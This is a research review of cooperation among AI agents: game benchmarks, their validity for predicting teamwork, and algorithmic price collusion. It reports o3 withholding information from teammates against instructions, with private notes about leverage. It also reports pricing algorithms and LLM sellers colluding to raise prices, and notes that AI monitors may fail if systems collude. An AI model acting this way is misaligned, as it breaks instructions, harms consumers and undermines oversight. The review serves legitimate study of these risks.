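Designers can change the game so that selfish agents have a reason to cooperate, instead of looking for cooperative agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this: playing repeatedly with the same partner, showing players a new partner's record, letting them delegate their choice to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts.

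A contract in the four-person public goods game might require anyone who contributes nothing to pay 5 tokens to each of the other three. A player who free-rides on three contributors would then earn 29 tokens instead of 44, less than the 32 they would earn by contributing. Contributing would be the better choice whatever the others did.

A mediator could announce that it will contribute for everyone if all four players delegate to it, and will otherwise contribute nothing for those who did. No player can then exploit the others by staying out, but one player's refusal ends cooperation for the whole group.

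Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support full cooperation among selfish players, as long as repeated interactions are likely to continue. For reputation, the proof requires players to see the records of their partners' earlier partners too. They also tested six models on four social dilemmas, telling each model to maximise its own points and letting the models propose and vote on contracts and mediators. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

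| Arrangement | Average score | Score after better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any of these arrangements, the newer models almost always defected, including two that weren't using extended reasoning. This seems to conflict with Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' finding that models without extended reasoning cooperated. But their models played 15 rounds with no stated goal, while Tewolde and colleagues' models played a single round and were told to maximise their own points.

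The weak results for reputation are surprising because people often cooperate with strangers who have good records. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They also cooperated more when the game was likely to end sooner, although players then have less reason to protect their reputations.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier for models to use because they state the new incentives openly, while a record needs interpretation. The agents also had no way to agree on what a bad record meant, since a defection might be greed or a fair punishment of another agent. Tewolde cautions that the experiment tested only one or two versions of each arrangement, so a better reputation system might do well.

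The gains can be divided unequally even when the average is high. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Some models were evidently better than others at profiting from the payments.

Only one of the four dilemmas, a three-player public goods game, has more than two players, so the averages mostly reflect two-player games. The last column also assumes that users switch to whichever models score best against the current population. Even with these arrangements, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject every contract, so cooperation isn't guaranteed.

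### What the designers still decide

These environments correct several weaknesses of the two-player game. Agents have to deal with strangers, learn what cooperation involves, and sometimes punish one agent without harming another. But the designers still choose who takes part. Agents in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could change groups, but they couldn't expel a free-rider or stop playing. CoopEval's reputation system assigned partners at random, so an agent with a bad record never ran out of partners.

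The designers usually define the benefits of cooperation too. Players in a public goods game know exactly how much each contribution returns to everyone, whereas members of a real group may disagree about what a project is worth or exaggerate their own costs. The games also rarely include outsiders whom the group could harm by cooperating. Tewolde lists this kind of collusion among the problems that researchers still need to test.

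CoopEval's most generous assumption is that enforcement never fails. The software carries out every contract, and the mediator always does what it announced. If a group has to enforce its own contracts, someone must do that work, and each member again has a reason to leave it to the others.

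## Whether game scores predict behaviour in other tasks

Developers want to know how AI agents will behave when they share a budget, divide up a project or negotiate with another company's agents. A game score helps only if it is related to that behaviour. It lacks construct validity if the game doesn't measure what researchers think it does, and predictive validity if the score doesn't predict behaviour in other tasks. A score can also predict performance in other tasks without measuring willingness to cooperate, because a more capable model may do better at both the game and those tasks.

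### Games and everyday behaviour in people

Economists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) had the same people play several standard games about sharing, trust and contributing to a common good. They also observed these people in social situations outside the games and asked them about their past behaviour. People's choices in the games may have been sincere, but they explained little of what the same people did in those situations or reported having done in the past, so the games had poor predictive validity.

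A single act is a noisy measure of character. Whether someone stops to help a stranger, for example, depends partly on whether they are late for a train. A weak correlation between game scores and behaviour in other tasks therefore doesn't prove that people have no stable tendency to cooperate.

Researchers can run an AI agent hundreds of times in both a game and a task, which removes much of this noise. But a language model's choices can change completely when the same payoffs come with a different story.

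### A commons without a dilemma

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) report a clear example of failed construct validity that they found in their own simulation. Groups of four language-model agents drew materials from a shared stock over eight periods. In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50, added whatever it drew, lost 20 per period and dropped out if its reserve reached zero. To survive all eight periods, an agent had to draw an average of at least 13.75 per period.

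Unlike in a real commons, no agent could harm another by taking too much, so none had a reason to hold back. The software granted every request in full, even when the stock was too small to cover it. A stock that fell to zero always refilled to 30, and its level had no effect on any agent's reserve.

The results resemble cooperation, but the stock could not have collapsed. All 135 groups kept their stock going to the end, and none of the 540 agents said afterwards that it would take the maximum whatever the others did. However, between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve, depending on the model, ran out because they had drawn too little. In a condition where the payoffs had no consequences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents drew about 18 units more in the last period than in the middle of the game. Nobody lost anything as a result, although in a real commons this would look like a last-minute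 betrayal.

Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the dilemma described in the prompt instead of the software's rules, though they accept there may be other explanations. They say the software should cap requests at the remaining stock and let it collapse, to create a real dilemma.

Researchers can catch this kind of fault before they test any model by replacing one agent with a script that always takes the maximum. They can then check that the script earns more than it would by holding back, and that the other agents earn less. In this simulation, the other agents would have earned the same whether or not the script held back.

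### Six games and four science tasks

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) is the most direct attempt to test whether language models' behaviour in games predicts how well they work together. The study tested 41 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its six games did not include the prisoner's dilemma or Hanabi.

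Ten copies of a model, in two groups of five, played each game. The players chose a number from 0 to 10 in each round:

| Game | What the number means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | Effort | Each player earns twice the lowest effort among all ten, minus their own effort |
| Common pool | Tokens taken from a pool of 100 | The remaining tokens triple, and all ten players share them |
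| Common pool with sanctions | Tokens taken from a pool of 100 | Players can also pay 1 token to remove 2 from a member of their own group |
| Collective risk | Tokens contributed | If the total over ten rounds is below 100, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses their savings |
| O-Ring | Units withdrawn for productive effort, at a cost of 1 each | Every player earns 20 if both groups produce enough, and nothing otherwise |
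| Public goods | Tokens put into a group pool | The tokens double, and the group's five members share them |

The common pool is close to a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. A player who takes one more token gains 0.7 overall, while each of the others loses 0.3. Weakest-Link is closer to a stag hunt, because high effort benefits a player only if everyone else also makes a high effort.

The same models then worked on four science tasks: tracking animal populations, detecting faults in sensor data, finding medical biomarkers and mapping resources. In each task, four teams of two or three agents handled the data, modelling, evaluation and writing in turn, and all four teams shared one budget. The datasets were artificial, so the researchers knew the right answers. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rated the final reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

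Kumar and colleagues ran the tasks under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, and fitted a statistical model with two levels. The first level treats a model's average choice in a game as a noisy estimate of its true tendency, θ. The second level predicts the rating of a report:

rating = α + β₁θ₁ + … + β₆θ₆ + controls + error.

The controls include the model's size, whether it is a reasoning model, and its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Each β is the change in the 0-to-1 rating when a model's tendency in that game rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same.

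| Tendency in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in Weakest-Link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Taking more from the common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking more despite possible sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contributing more to collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawing more in O-Ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Contributing more to public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

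The researchers calculate that all of these effects are distinguishable from zero except the common pool's effect on completeness. They conclude that cooperative tendencies predict how well a team of agents will do, even after accounting for general ability.

### Why the cooperative profiles are hard to interpret

The table doesn't show that more cooperative models write better reports. The cooperative direction is clear in four games: Weakest-Link, public goods and the two common-pool games. Across these games and the three ratings, more cooperation went with better reports in four of the twelve cases and worse reports in seven, with one unclear.

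The O-Ring result is the most consistent but also the hardest to interpret. Kumar and colleagues describe models that withdraw more as greedy or disengaged, but players contribute to production by withdrawing units. If all ten players withdraw 5 units each, both groups fail. If they withdraw 6 each, both groups succeed and each player ends with 14 points. If they withdraw 10 each, both groups still succeed, but each player ends with only 10 points. A high average withdrawal can therefore mean waste, while a low one can mean that a model contributes too little, and the negative effects in the table don't distinguish between the two.

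Several small models may not have been responding to the games at all, since they chose numbers close to 10 in nearly every game. They made almost the maximum effort in Weakest-Link, which looks cooperative, but also took almost the maximum from the common pool, which looks selfish. In the collective-risk game they contributed about 9 tokens a round, when 1 each would have met the target.

If models that take a lot from one common pool also take a lot from the other, the two effects are hard to separate statistically. That may be why the effects on quality are so large and have opposite signs. A model one standard deviation higher on both would gain only about 0.13 in quality. When Kumar and colleagues estimated the game tendencies first, without using the science results, these two effects shrank to +0.418 and −0.261. Most of the other results changed less.

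The sample is also smaller than it appears, because each model's game scores are the same in every condition. The 3,473 combinations therefore contain only 41 independent sets of game scores. The equation predicts the ratings from 11 characteristics of each model and has no term for anything else that makes one model's reports consistently better or worse, so the margins of error are probably too narrow. Some models also count more than others, because one ran under only six conditions and another under 179.

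The accuracy ratings, which matter most for a scientific report, were the least reliable. The two AI judges' accuracy ratings correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.88 for their quality ratings. When two experts rated 50 of the reports, the first judge's accuracy ratings differed from theirs by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. Averaging over many reports removes random errors but not a consistent bias, and the largest effect of any game on accuracy was 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

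Kumar and colleagues also prompted the agents to think about what the others believed and intended, which avoids much of the problem of comparing different models. On a scale from 0 (the group's best outcome) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), the prompt moved play in the games 0.035 closer to 0. In the science tasks, it raised completeness by 0.023 but had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality. The improvement in the games may have been too small to carry over, but the result is still evidence against assuming that better play leads to better work.

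The science tasks also gave the agents a common aim. Agents could waste the shared budget, but the instructions gave them no separate reward for doing so. This made the tasks more like Hanabi than like the prisoner's dilemma, whereas most of the games tested selfishness. The results may also not extend to the most capable models, which are larger than any in the experiment.

### What ratings across many games correlate with

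*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and compared their game ratings with their scores on six other benchmarks. Those benchmarks test knowledge, theory of mind and privacy, so they can't show how the models would behave on a job.

Ratings from games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf, correlated strongly with tests of general knowledge and theory of mind, at 0.76 to 0.90. Ratings from simple matrix games, which include the prisoner's dilemma, correlated with the same tests at only 0.38 to 0.58. With ten models, a correlation has to be about 0.65 before chance is unlikely to explain it, so the matrix-game correlations could easily be due to chance.

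SocialGym is also a poor measure of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because it counts which model scored more. This rule favours constant defection over tit for tat, and it gives two models that cooperate in every round the same result, a tie, as two that always defect.

More specific measures predicted behaviour better than overall ratings did. He et al. counted how often models gave away a secret in two of the games. How often models kept the secret correlated with their results on a test of privacy judgement at 0.76 in one game and 0.65 in the other, while their overall ratings correlated with those results at only 0.28. Researchers who want to forecast a particular behaviour should probably measure that behaviour in the game as well as who won.

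### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied a kind of failure that neither the prisoner's dilemma nor Hanabi would reveal. Ten copies of a model worked in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Agents could request information, send it and submit finished tasks without limit or penalty, and they kept a copy of any information they sent.

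Every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue, so the best policy was simply to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for, and submit each task as soon as it could. A program that did this completed 204 tasks on average. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17% of that), and the less capable o3-mini completed 103 (50%).

A low total could mean the agents didn't help, or that they were bad at asking for information and submitting tasks. To separate these possibilities, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software asked for every missing piece, and the agents only had to decide whether to send it. In the other, software answered every request, and the agents only had to ask for the right information and submit their tasks. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the best possible total.

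| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

When replies were automatic, o3 did almost perfectly, so it could ask for information and finish its tasks. It did no better than before when requests were automatic instead, which suggests it was failing to send information. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped when asked but was bad at getting what it needed.

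This is a useful but imperfect way to separate unwillingness from inability. Automating the requests should have made the work easier, yet o3-mini's result fell from 50% to 17%. Something about that condition must have changed its behaviour, perhaps the large number of incoming requests. With nothing automated, o3-mini sent truthful information in response to about 95% of requests, so the evidence that it withholds information is weak. The evidence that o3 withholds information is stronger, because it answered only about 60% of requests in both conditions.

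The agents also wrote private notes before they acted. About 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there were no rules about trading. Such notes may be rationalisations instead of the actual reasons for a decision, but they fit o3's behaviour. Withholding went against the instructions, though it could have benefited a selfish agent if a partner sent something in return.

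A bonus for the sender worth a tenth of a task raised o3's total from 34 to 100, and spelling out the best policy raised it from 34 to 63. GPT-5-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also consider unwilling to share, gained more from the explicit policy than from the bonus, so the bonus isn't always the better remedy for unwilling models, with the explicit policy better only for confused ones.

The prisoner's dilemma wouldn't expose this failure because defecting earns points. A model that defects may be responding to the payoffs, and one that cooperates in a long game may expect its partner to reward it. Neither result shows whether the model would help when it has nothing to gain or lose.

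Hanabi wouldn't expose a tendency to withhold help either, because the players share one score and a player who withholds a useful hint lowers their own result. o3 played Hanabi well enough for Ramesh and colleagues to use its games to train a smaller model. In the simulated company, each agent had its own revenue and could see everyone else's, which may have encouraged o3 to compete.

Across the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, general capability had almost no correlation with the number of tasks completed. Eight models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier. But the comparison between o3 and o3-mini shows that a more capable model doesn't always cooperate better.

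### A method that helped more in games than in work

Researchers can also test whether a technique that improves play in a game helps with other tasks. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had agents rate each partner's warmth (such as honesty and willingness to collaborate) and competence (such as skill and reliability). The agents updated these ratings as they worked and consulted them before acting.

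In the games, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, played 50 rounds with scripted partners that differed in how often they cooperated and how often their actions succeeded. The ratings reduced the model's shortfall from the best possible payoff by 77% in the stag hunt and 42% in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma, however, playing better didn't mean cooperating more. These are the model's payoffs:

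| The model's choice | Competent partner stays silent | Competent partner testifies | Partner's action fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testify (defect) | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Stay silent (cooperate) | −0.5 | −10 | −0.5 |

The model does better by defecting against a competent partner, even a friendly one, and by cooperating with an incompetent partner, even a hostile one. The scripted partners never retaliated, so the model had no future cooperation to protect. A model that played perfectly would exploit every reliable cooperator, but in the stag hunt it would cooperate with partners that were both willing and able.

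Abdurahman and colleagues then tried the method on longer tasks from a benchmark called MultiAgentBench. When Qwen3-8B used its own ratings, its task scores changed as follows:

| Task | Without ratings | With ratings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 43.3 | 55.8 | +29% |
| Coding under a central planner | 45.8 | 53.0 | +16% |
| Writing a research proposal | 62.8 | 70.0 | +11% |
| Bargaining | 59.1 | 60.5 | +2% |
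| Coding as equals | 57.4 | 56.8 | −1% |

The method helped most in Werewolf, where players have to work out whom to trust, and hardly at all in bargaining. When agents wrote code together as equals, their coordination rating rose from 74 to 86, but their task score didn't improve. A benchmark that measured only coordination would have suggested that the agents were doing better work.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, gained much less from its own ratings, which tended to be vague and flattering. It improved significantly only at coding. Abdurahman and colleagues used only Qwen3-8B in the main game experiments, so they can't show whether the models that gain most in games also gain most on work tasks.

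### What a decisive study would need

None of these experiments establishes whether scores in the repeated prisoner's dilemma or Hanabi predict behaviour in other tasks, though there are hints from other studies. Training on Hanabi helped one small model in an unrelated group guessing game, but better record-keeping could explain the improvement. The training methods that worked best in Hanabi did not work best in the card game Yōkai. To settle the question, a study would have to test whether scores in both games predict behaviour in tasks chosen for that purpose.

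The tasks should differ in the same way that the games do. In one, agents might share a computing budget while their users judge each agent only on its own output, which creates a temptation to take too much. In another, agents might have a common goal but exchange only a few short messages, so that they have to infer what their colleagues know. If the games measure what researchers think they do, the results should look like this:

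| | Task with a temptation | Task with few messages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Predicts the result | Predicts little |
| Success with strangers in Hanabi | Predicts little | Predicts the result |

If both games predicted both tasks equally well, they would probably be measuring general ability. To check this, researchers could have each agent do a version of the tasks alone. They could also automate part of the exchange, as Yadav and colleagues did, to find out whether an agent that fails to help is unwilling or unable.

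The choice of game measures matters as much as the choice of tasks. An overall cooperation rate depends too much on the partner. Better measures would be how an agent responds to a single defection, whether it forgives, and what it does when it knows the game is about to end. In Hanabi, an agent's scores with unfamiliar partners would be more useful than its scores with copies of itself. Researchers should repeat both games with different prompts, because a tendency that disappears when the wording changes is unlikely to predict behaviour in other tasks.

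The study would also need many different models, including the most capable ones, because repeated runs of the same model don't increase the number of models in the sample. With 41 models, a single correlation of about 0.31 is unlikely to be due to chance, but testing dozens of correlations would produce some of that size by chance. Researchers should therefore choose a few predictions in advance. The strongest test would be to fit the statistics on some models, forecast the results of others, preferably from different developers, and check whether forecasts that use game scores are more accurate than those based on general ability alone.

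Even a successful forecast may not be worth using if the task itself is quick to run. Kumar and colleagues' six games took about a minute and a half, but reliable scores required around 20 repetitions, or about half an hour. One run of the science task took about ten minutes, so a developer could run it three times in that half hour and observe the teamwork directly. Games would be more useful for forecasting behaviour in tasks that are too slow, expensive or dangerous to try first.

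## Cooperation or competition as the aim

In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, two bank robbers cooperate by staying silent, and the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences. This is the best joint outcome in the payoff table because the table lists only the robbers' payoffs, and the bank's customers would probably rank the outcomes differently. Most games that researchers use to test cooperation between AI agents also omit outsiders, so a high score could mean that the agents work well together at somebody else's expense.

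### The case for studying cooperation

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) called for a research programme on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. In one of their examples, a car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may be willing to make room, but only if the car won't stop in their lane. Both would gain, but each has to understand what the other wants, communicate, and trust the other to keep the deal. Dafoe and colleagues want researchers to study these skills, along with the institutions, such as norms and laws, that help whole populations cooperate.

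Dafoe, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) made the case to a wider audience in *Cooperative AI*, a comment in *Nature*. They argued that most headline multi-agent results had come from two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and poker, although pure conflict is "vanishingly rare in the real world". MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker* reports a similar complaint from Iyad Rahwan, an MIT professor, who called this a blind spot in AI research.

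Zero-sum games dominated the headline results, but they were less dominant in the wider literature. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers by the kind of situation they studied, then looked at which papers other researchers cited. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict (zero-sum games), compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the keywords are a rough guide. By 2020, they already saw researchers turning to Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked.

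Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare, citing Robinson and Goforth's set of 144 two-player games. In a game of pure conflict, the two players rank the four outcomes in opposite order. Only six of the 144 games, or about 4%, meet this definition.

By the same calculation, only six of the 144 games give both players identical rankings, as Hanabi does. If rarity among possible games were a good reason to neglect chess, it would be an equally good reason to neglect Hanabi. The calculation best supports studying mixed-motive games, which make up the other 132. It can't show how often people meet each kind of game in real life, and Dafoe and colleagues don't measure this.

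They add that pure conflict is almost impossible with three or more players, because two of them can usually gain by joining forces, "if only against the third player". This is true, but they count ganging up on somebody as an opportunity for cooperation.

The *Nature* comment (2021) also considers cooperative intelligence unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's summary. The evidence since then is mixed. Many language models reciprocate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without special training, and the best ones play Hanabi passably. But OpenAI's o3 withheld information from its teammates even though it lost nothing by sharing it, and did worse than the less capable o3-mini.

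Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the comment in his *Alignment Newsletter*, shared its goals but was less sure how to reach them. The comment promoted reinforcement learning with several agents, whereas Shah suggested that it might work better to train a large language model on text and then fine-tune it to be cooperative, using human judgements. Later research has made his suggestion look more practical, since language models can now play both games from a written description. Human judges would still need to decide which kinds of cooperation they want.

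### What opponents can teach

Researchers had good reasons to work on zero-sum games. The *Nature* comment itself notes that these games are easy to benchmark, since the test is whether the AI can beat its opponent, and that agents can practise against opponents at their own level.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) explain why such practice is valuable in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They imagine a one-player version of Go where the player tries to surround as much of the board as possible. The player soon discovers that the best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and then has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, whose stones get in the way, produces a game that has occupied people for millennia. Each improvement by one player sets the other a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call this self-generated sequence of challenges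 an autocurriculum. Without one, researchers have to keep designing harder tasks by hand.

The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders and as many seekers moved around a simulated space that contained boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the opposite score. Seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but earned no points directly for doing so.

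The agents went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million games, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents move a box while standing on it.
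6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, so the agents had created problems for each other that the designers hadn't anticipated. But the agents' skills were less general than the list might suggest. On separate tests of abilities such as navigation and construction, agents trained on hide-and-seek often learned faster or ended with higher scores than untrained ones, but the differences were "not drastic".

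Competition between teams also gave agents a reason to coordinate within them. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Each extra hider added less than the first, perhaps because the number of boxes was limited. Teammates shared one reward and, in the main experiments, one policy, so their coordination was closer to self-play in Hanabi than to cooperation between strangers.

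An autocurriculum can also stop producing anything new. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player learns to beat rock with paper, the other can learn to play scissors, and the first can then return to rock. Leibo and colleagues warn that agents can repeat such a cycle indefinitely, relearning what they have forgotten. Successful training programmes usually make agents play against varied older policies as well as the latest one.

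Mixed-motive games can also generate new problems. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one social dilemma tends to create another, as when a fishing community hires watchmen to prevent overfishing and then has to get everyone to pay them. This sequence of problems is also an autocurriculum. Their argument supports training agents in groups, but it doesn't favour zero-sum games over mixed-motive ones.

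One advantage of two-player zero-sum games over Hanabi is that a policy can guarantee a minimum average result against any opponent. Dafoe and colleagues note that such a policy is relatively easy to compute. Work on zero-sum games can also help with other kinds of games. Researchers developed counterfactual regret minimization for poker and later used it to improve agents in mixed-motive games.

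### When rivalry protects outsiders

People sometimes want agents to compete even after training. Dafoe and colleagues give examples of cooperation that societies forbid, such as students sharing answers in an exam and firms coordinating prices.

Price-fixing has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and together sell 2,000 litres a day. Each can charge either 3 or 5 cents a litre above cost. If they charge the same, they split the sales equally. If one is cheaper, it sells 1,800 litres and the other sells 200. The table shows each station's daily profit in euros.

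| | Station A earns | Station B earns | Drivers pay above cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the high price | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Only A charges the low price | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Only B charges the low price | 10 | 54 | 64 |
| Both charge the low price | 30 | 30 | 60 |

For the stations, keeping the price high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. A threat of permanent retaliation can keep both prices high if the chance of trading again the next day is at least (54 − 50)/(54 − 30), or about 17%. Real petrol stations can be almost certain that they will. A benchmark that counted only the stations' payoffs would give the highest score to the outcome that costs drivers an extra 40 euros a day.

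Drivers may lose more than the stations gain. If drivers bought 10% less petrol when both prices were high, the stations would earn 90 euros between them, 30 more than at the low price. But drivers would pay 36 euros more for the 1,800 litres they still bought, and some would go without petrol they would have bought at the low price.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, allow for such cases by classifying failures according to what the agents want and what people want from them:

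- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals partly differ.
- Collusion is cooperation that people don't want.

Researchers demonstrated miscoordination by training two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One copy learned American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they move left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while copies without this training failed in two (5%). Because the researchers deliberately chose incompatible conventions, the experiment shows how serious such a mismatch can be but not how often one will arise. Hanabi tests for the same kind of failure.

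Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection meets this definition. When one player exploits the other by defecting while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Any change that helps the cooperator hurts the defector, so this outcome doesn't count as conflict. A test based on this definition alone would miss exploitation, which is as central to the game as mutual defection.

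Collusion also matters for AI safety because some proposals for controlling advanced AI systems use one system to check another's work. Hammond and colleagues warn that such checks may fail if the two systems learn to cooperate.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether sellers' algorithms could learn to collude on their own. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to set prices repeatedly in a simulated market, and they could not communicate. The working-paper version describes a market with a constant cost per unit sold and logit demand, so a cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them.

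The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. Bad training alone could lead two algorithms to overcharge, but Calvano and colleagues found that these algorithms also punished price cuts. After a cut, prices stayed low for a limited time and then gradually rose again. Temporary punishment is more forgiving than permanent retaliation and can be just as effective. In the petrol example, a station gains 4 euros by undercutting for a day and loses 20 for each day that both stations then charge the low price, so one day of punishment is enough to deter undercutting if the chance of another day's trading is at least 20%.

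The result held when the researchers gave the sellers different costs, changed the number of sellers, or added uncertainty. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, and the learning method can affect which one a pair reaches, so this result need not conflict with experiments in which two independent learners almost always ended up defecting. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on controlling collusion between language models, notes that how stable collusion is in such pricing experiments depends on the timing of moves and on what the sellers can observe.

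These simulations had only a few sellers, and nobody designed the algorithms to collude. They show that collusion can arise without an agreement or any intention to form one, but they can't show how common it is in real markets, where costs and customers keep changing and a seller may not be able to afford long trial and error.

### The German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in real prices. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but the researchers had no list of the stations that used it. Firms rarely disclose that they use such software, which is one reason such evidence is scarce, as the same team explained in an earlier article (2022). The researchers instead searched each station's price records for an abrupt change in patterns typical of algorithmic pricing. Most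 of the changes they found came around the time the software became available.

The researchers also had to account for stations choosing whether to adopt the software. If stations that expected higher profits were more likely to adopt it, their margins would have risen anyway. They therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station itself. A headquarters' decision affects whether a station gets the software but is less likely to depend on conditions there.

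After stations adopted the software, margins rose only at those with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version of the study. Harrington (2024) quotes a later version, which found that margins in markets with three stations rose only if all three adopted the software.

This pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had simply been better at predicting what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have benefited too. A 28% rise in margins is much smaller than a 28% rise in prices. On petrol that sells for €1.40 a litre with a margin of 8 cents, it would add about 2 cents to the price.

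The study doesn't establish that the algorithms learned to punish price cuts, as algorithms did in the simulations, because the researchers saw prices and not the programs that set them. Two stations might instead have bought software from the same supplier. Harrington points out that petrol stations are likely customers for outside developers because pricing petrol is so complicated, and that a developer could give competing stations similar pricing rules. Drivers would pay more in either case, but a regulator would need different remedies. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, concluded in their own summary only that adoption "may have softened competition".

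Collusion by algorithms also raises legal difficulties. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which firms communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't. Hammond and colleagues note that intent is hard to attribute to a simple trading algorithm, and that existing laws may not cover everything algorithms do. Plaintiffs have brought claims about pricing software, but judges had not yet evaluated the ones Harrington discusses.

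### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models in charge of pricing in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. This fits the evidence from the prisoner's dilemma, where a different story around the same payoffs could completely change a model's choices. A company could therefore end up with collusive prices because of a phrase that nobody thought was important.

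Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to make. The firms could remember earlier rounds but not communicate directly. They came to specialise in different products, so each faced less competition. But specialisation can be efficient if each firm is better at making one of the products, so researchers have to compare the result with what competing firms would have produced.

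The same paper cites work by Affonso on "vertical" collusion between an online marketplace and its sellers. The two sides independently learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents based on language models. Because the marketplace and the sellers aren't competitors, looking for similar prices among rival sellers might not reveal the collusion.

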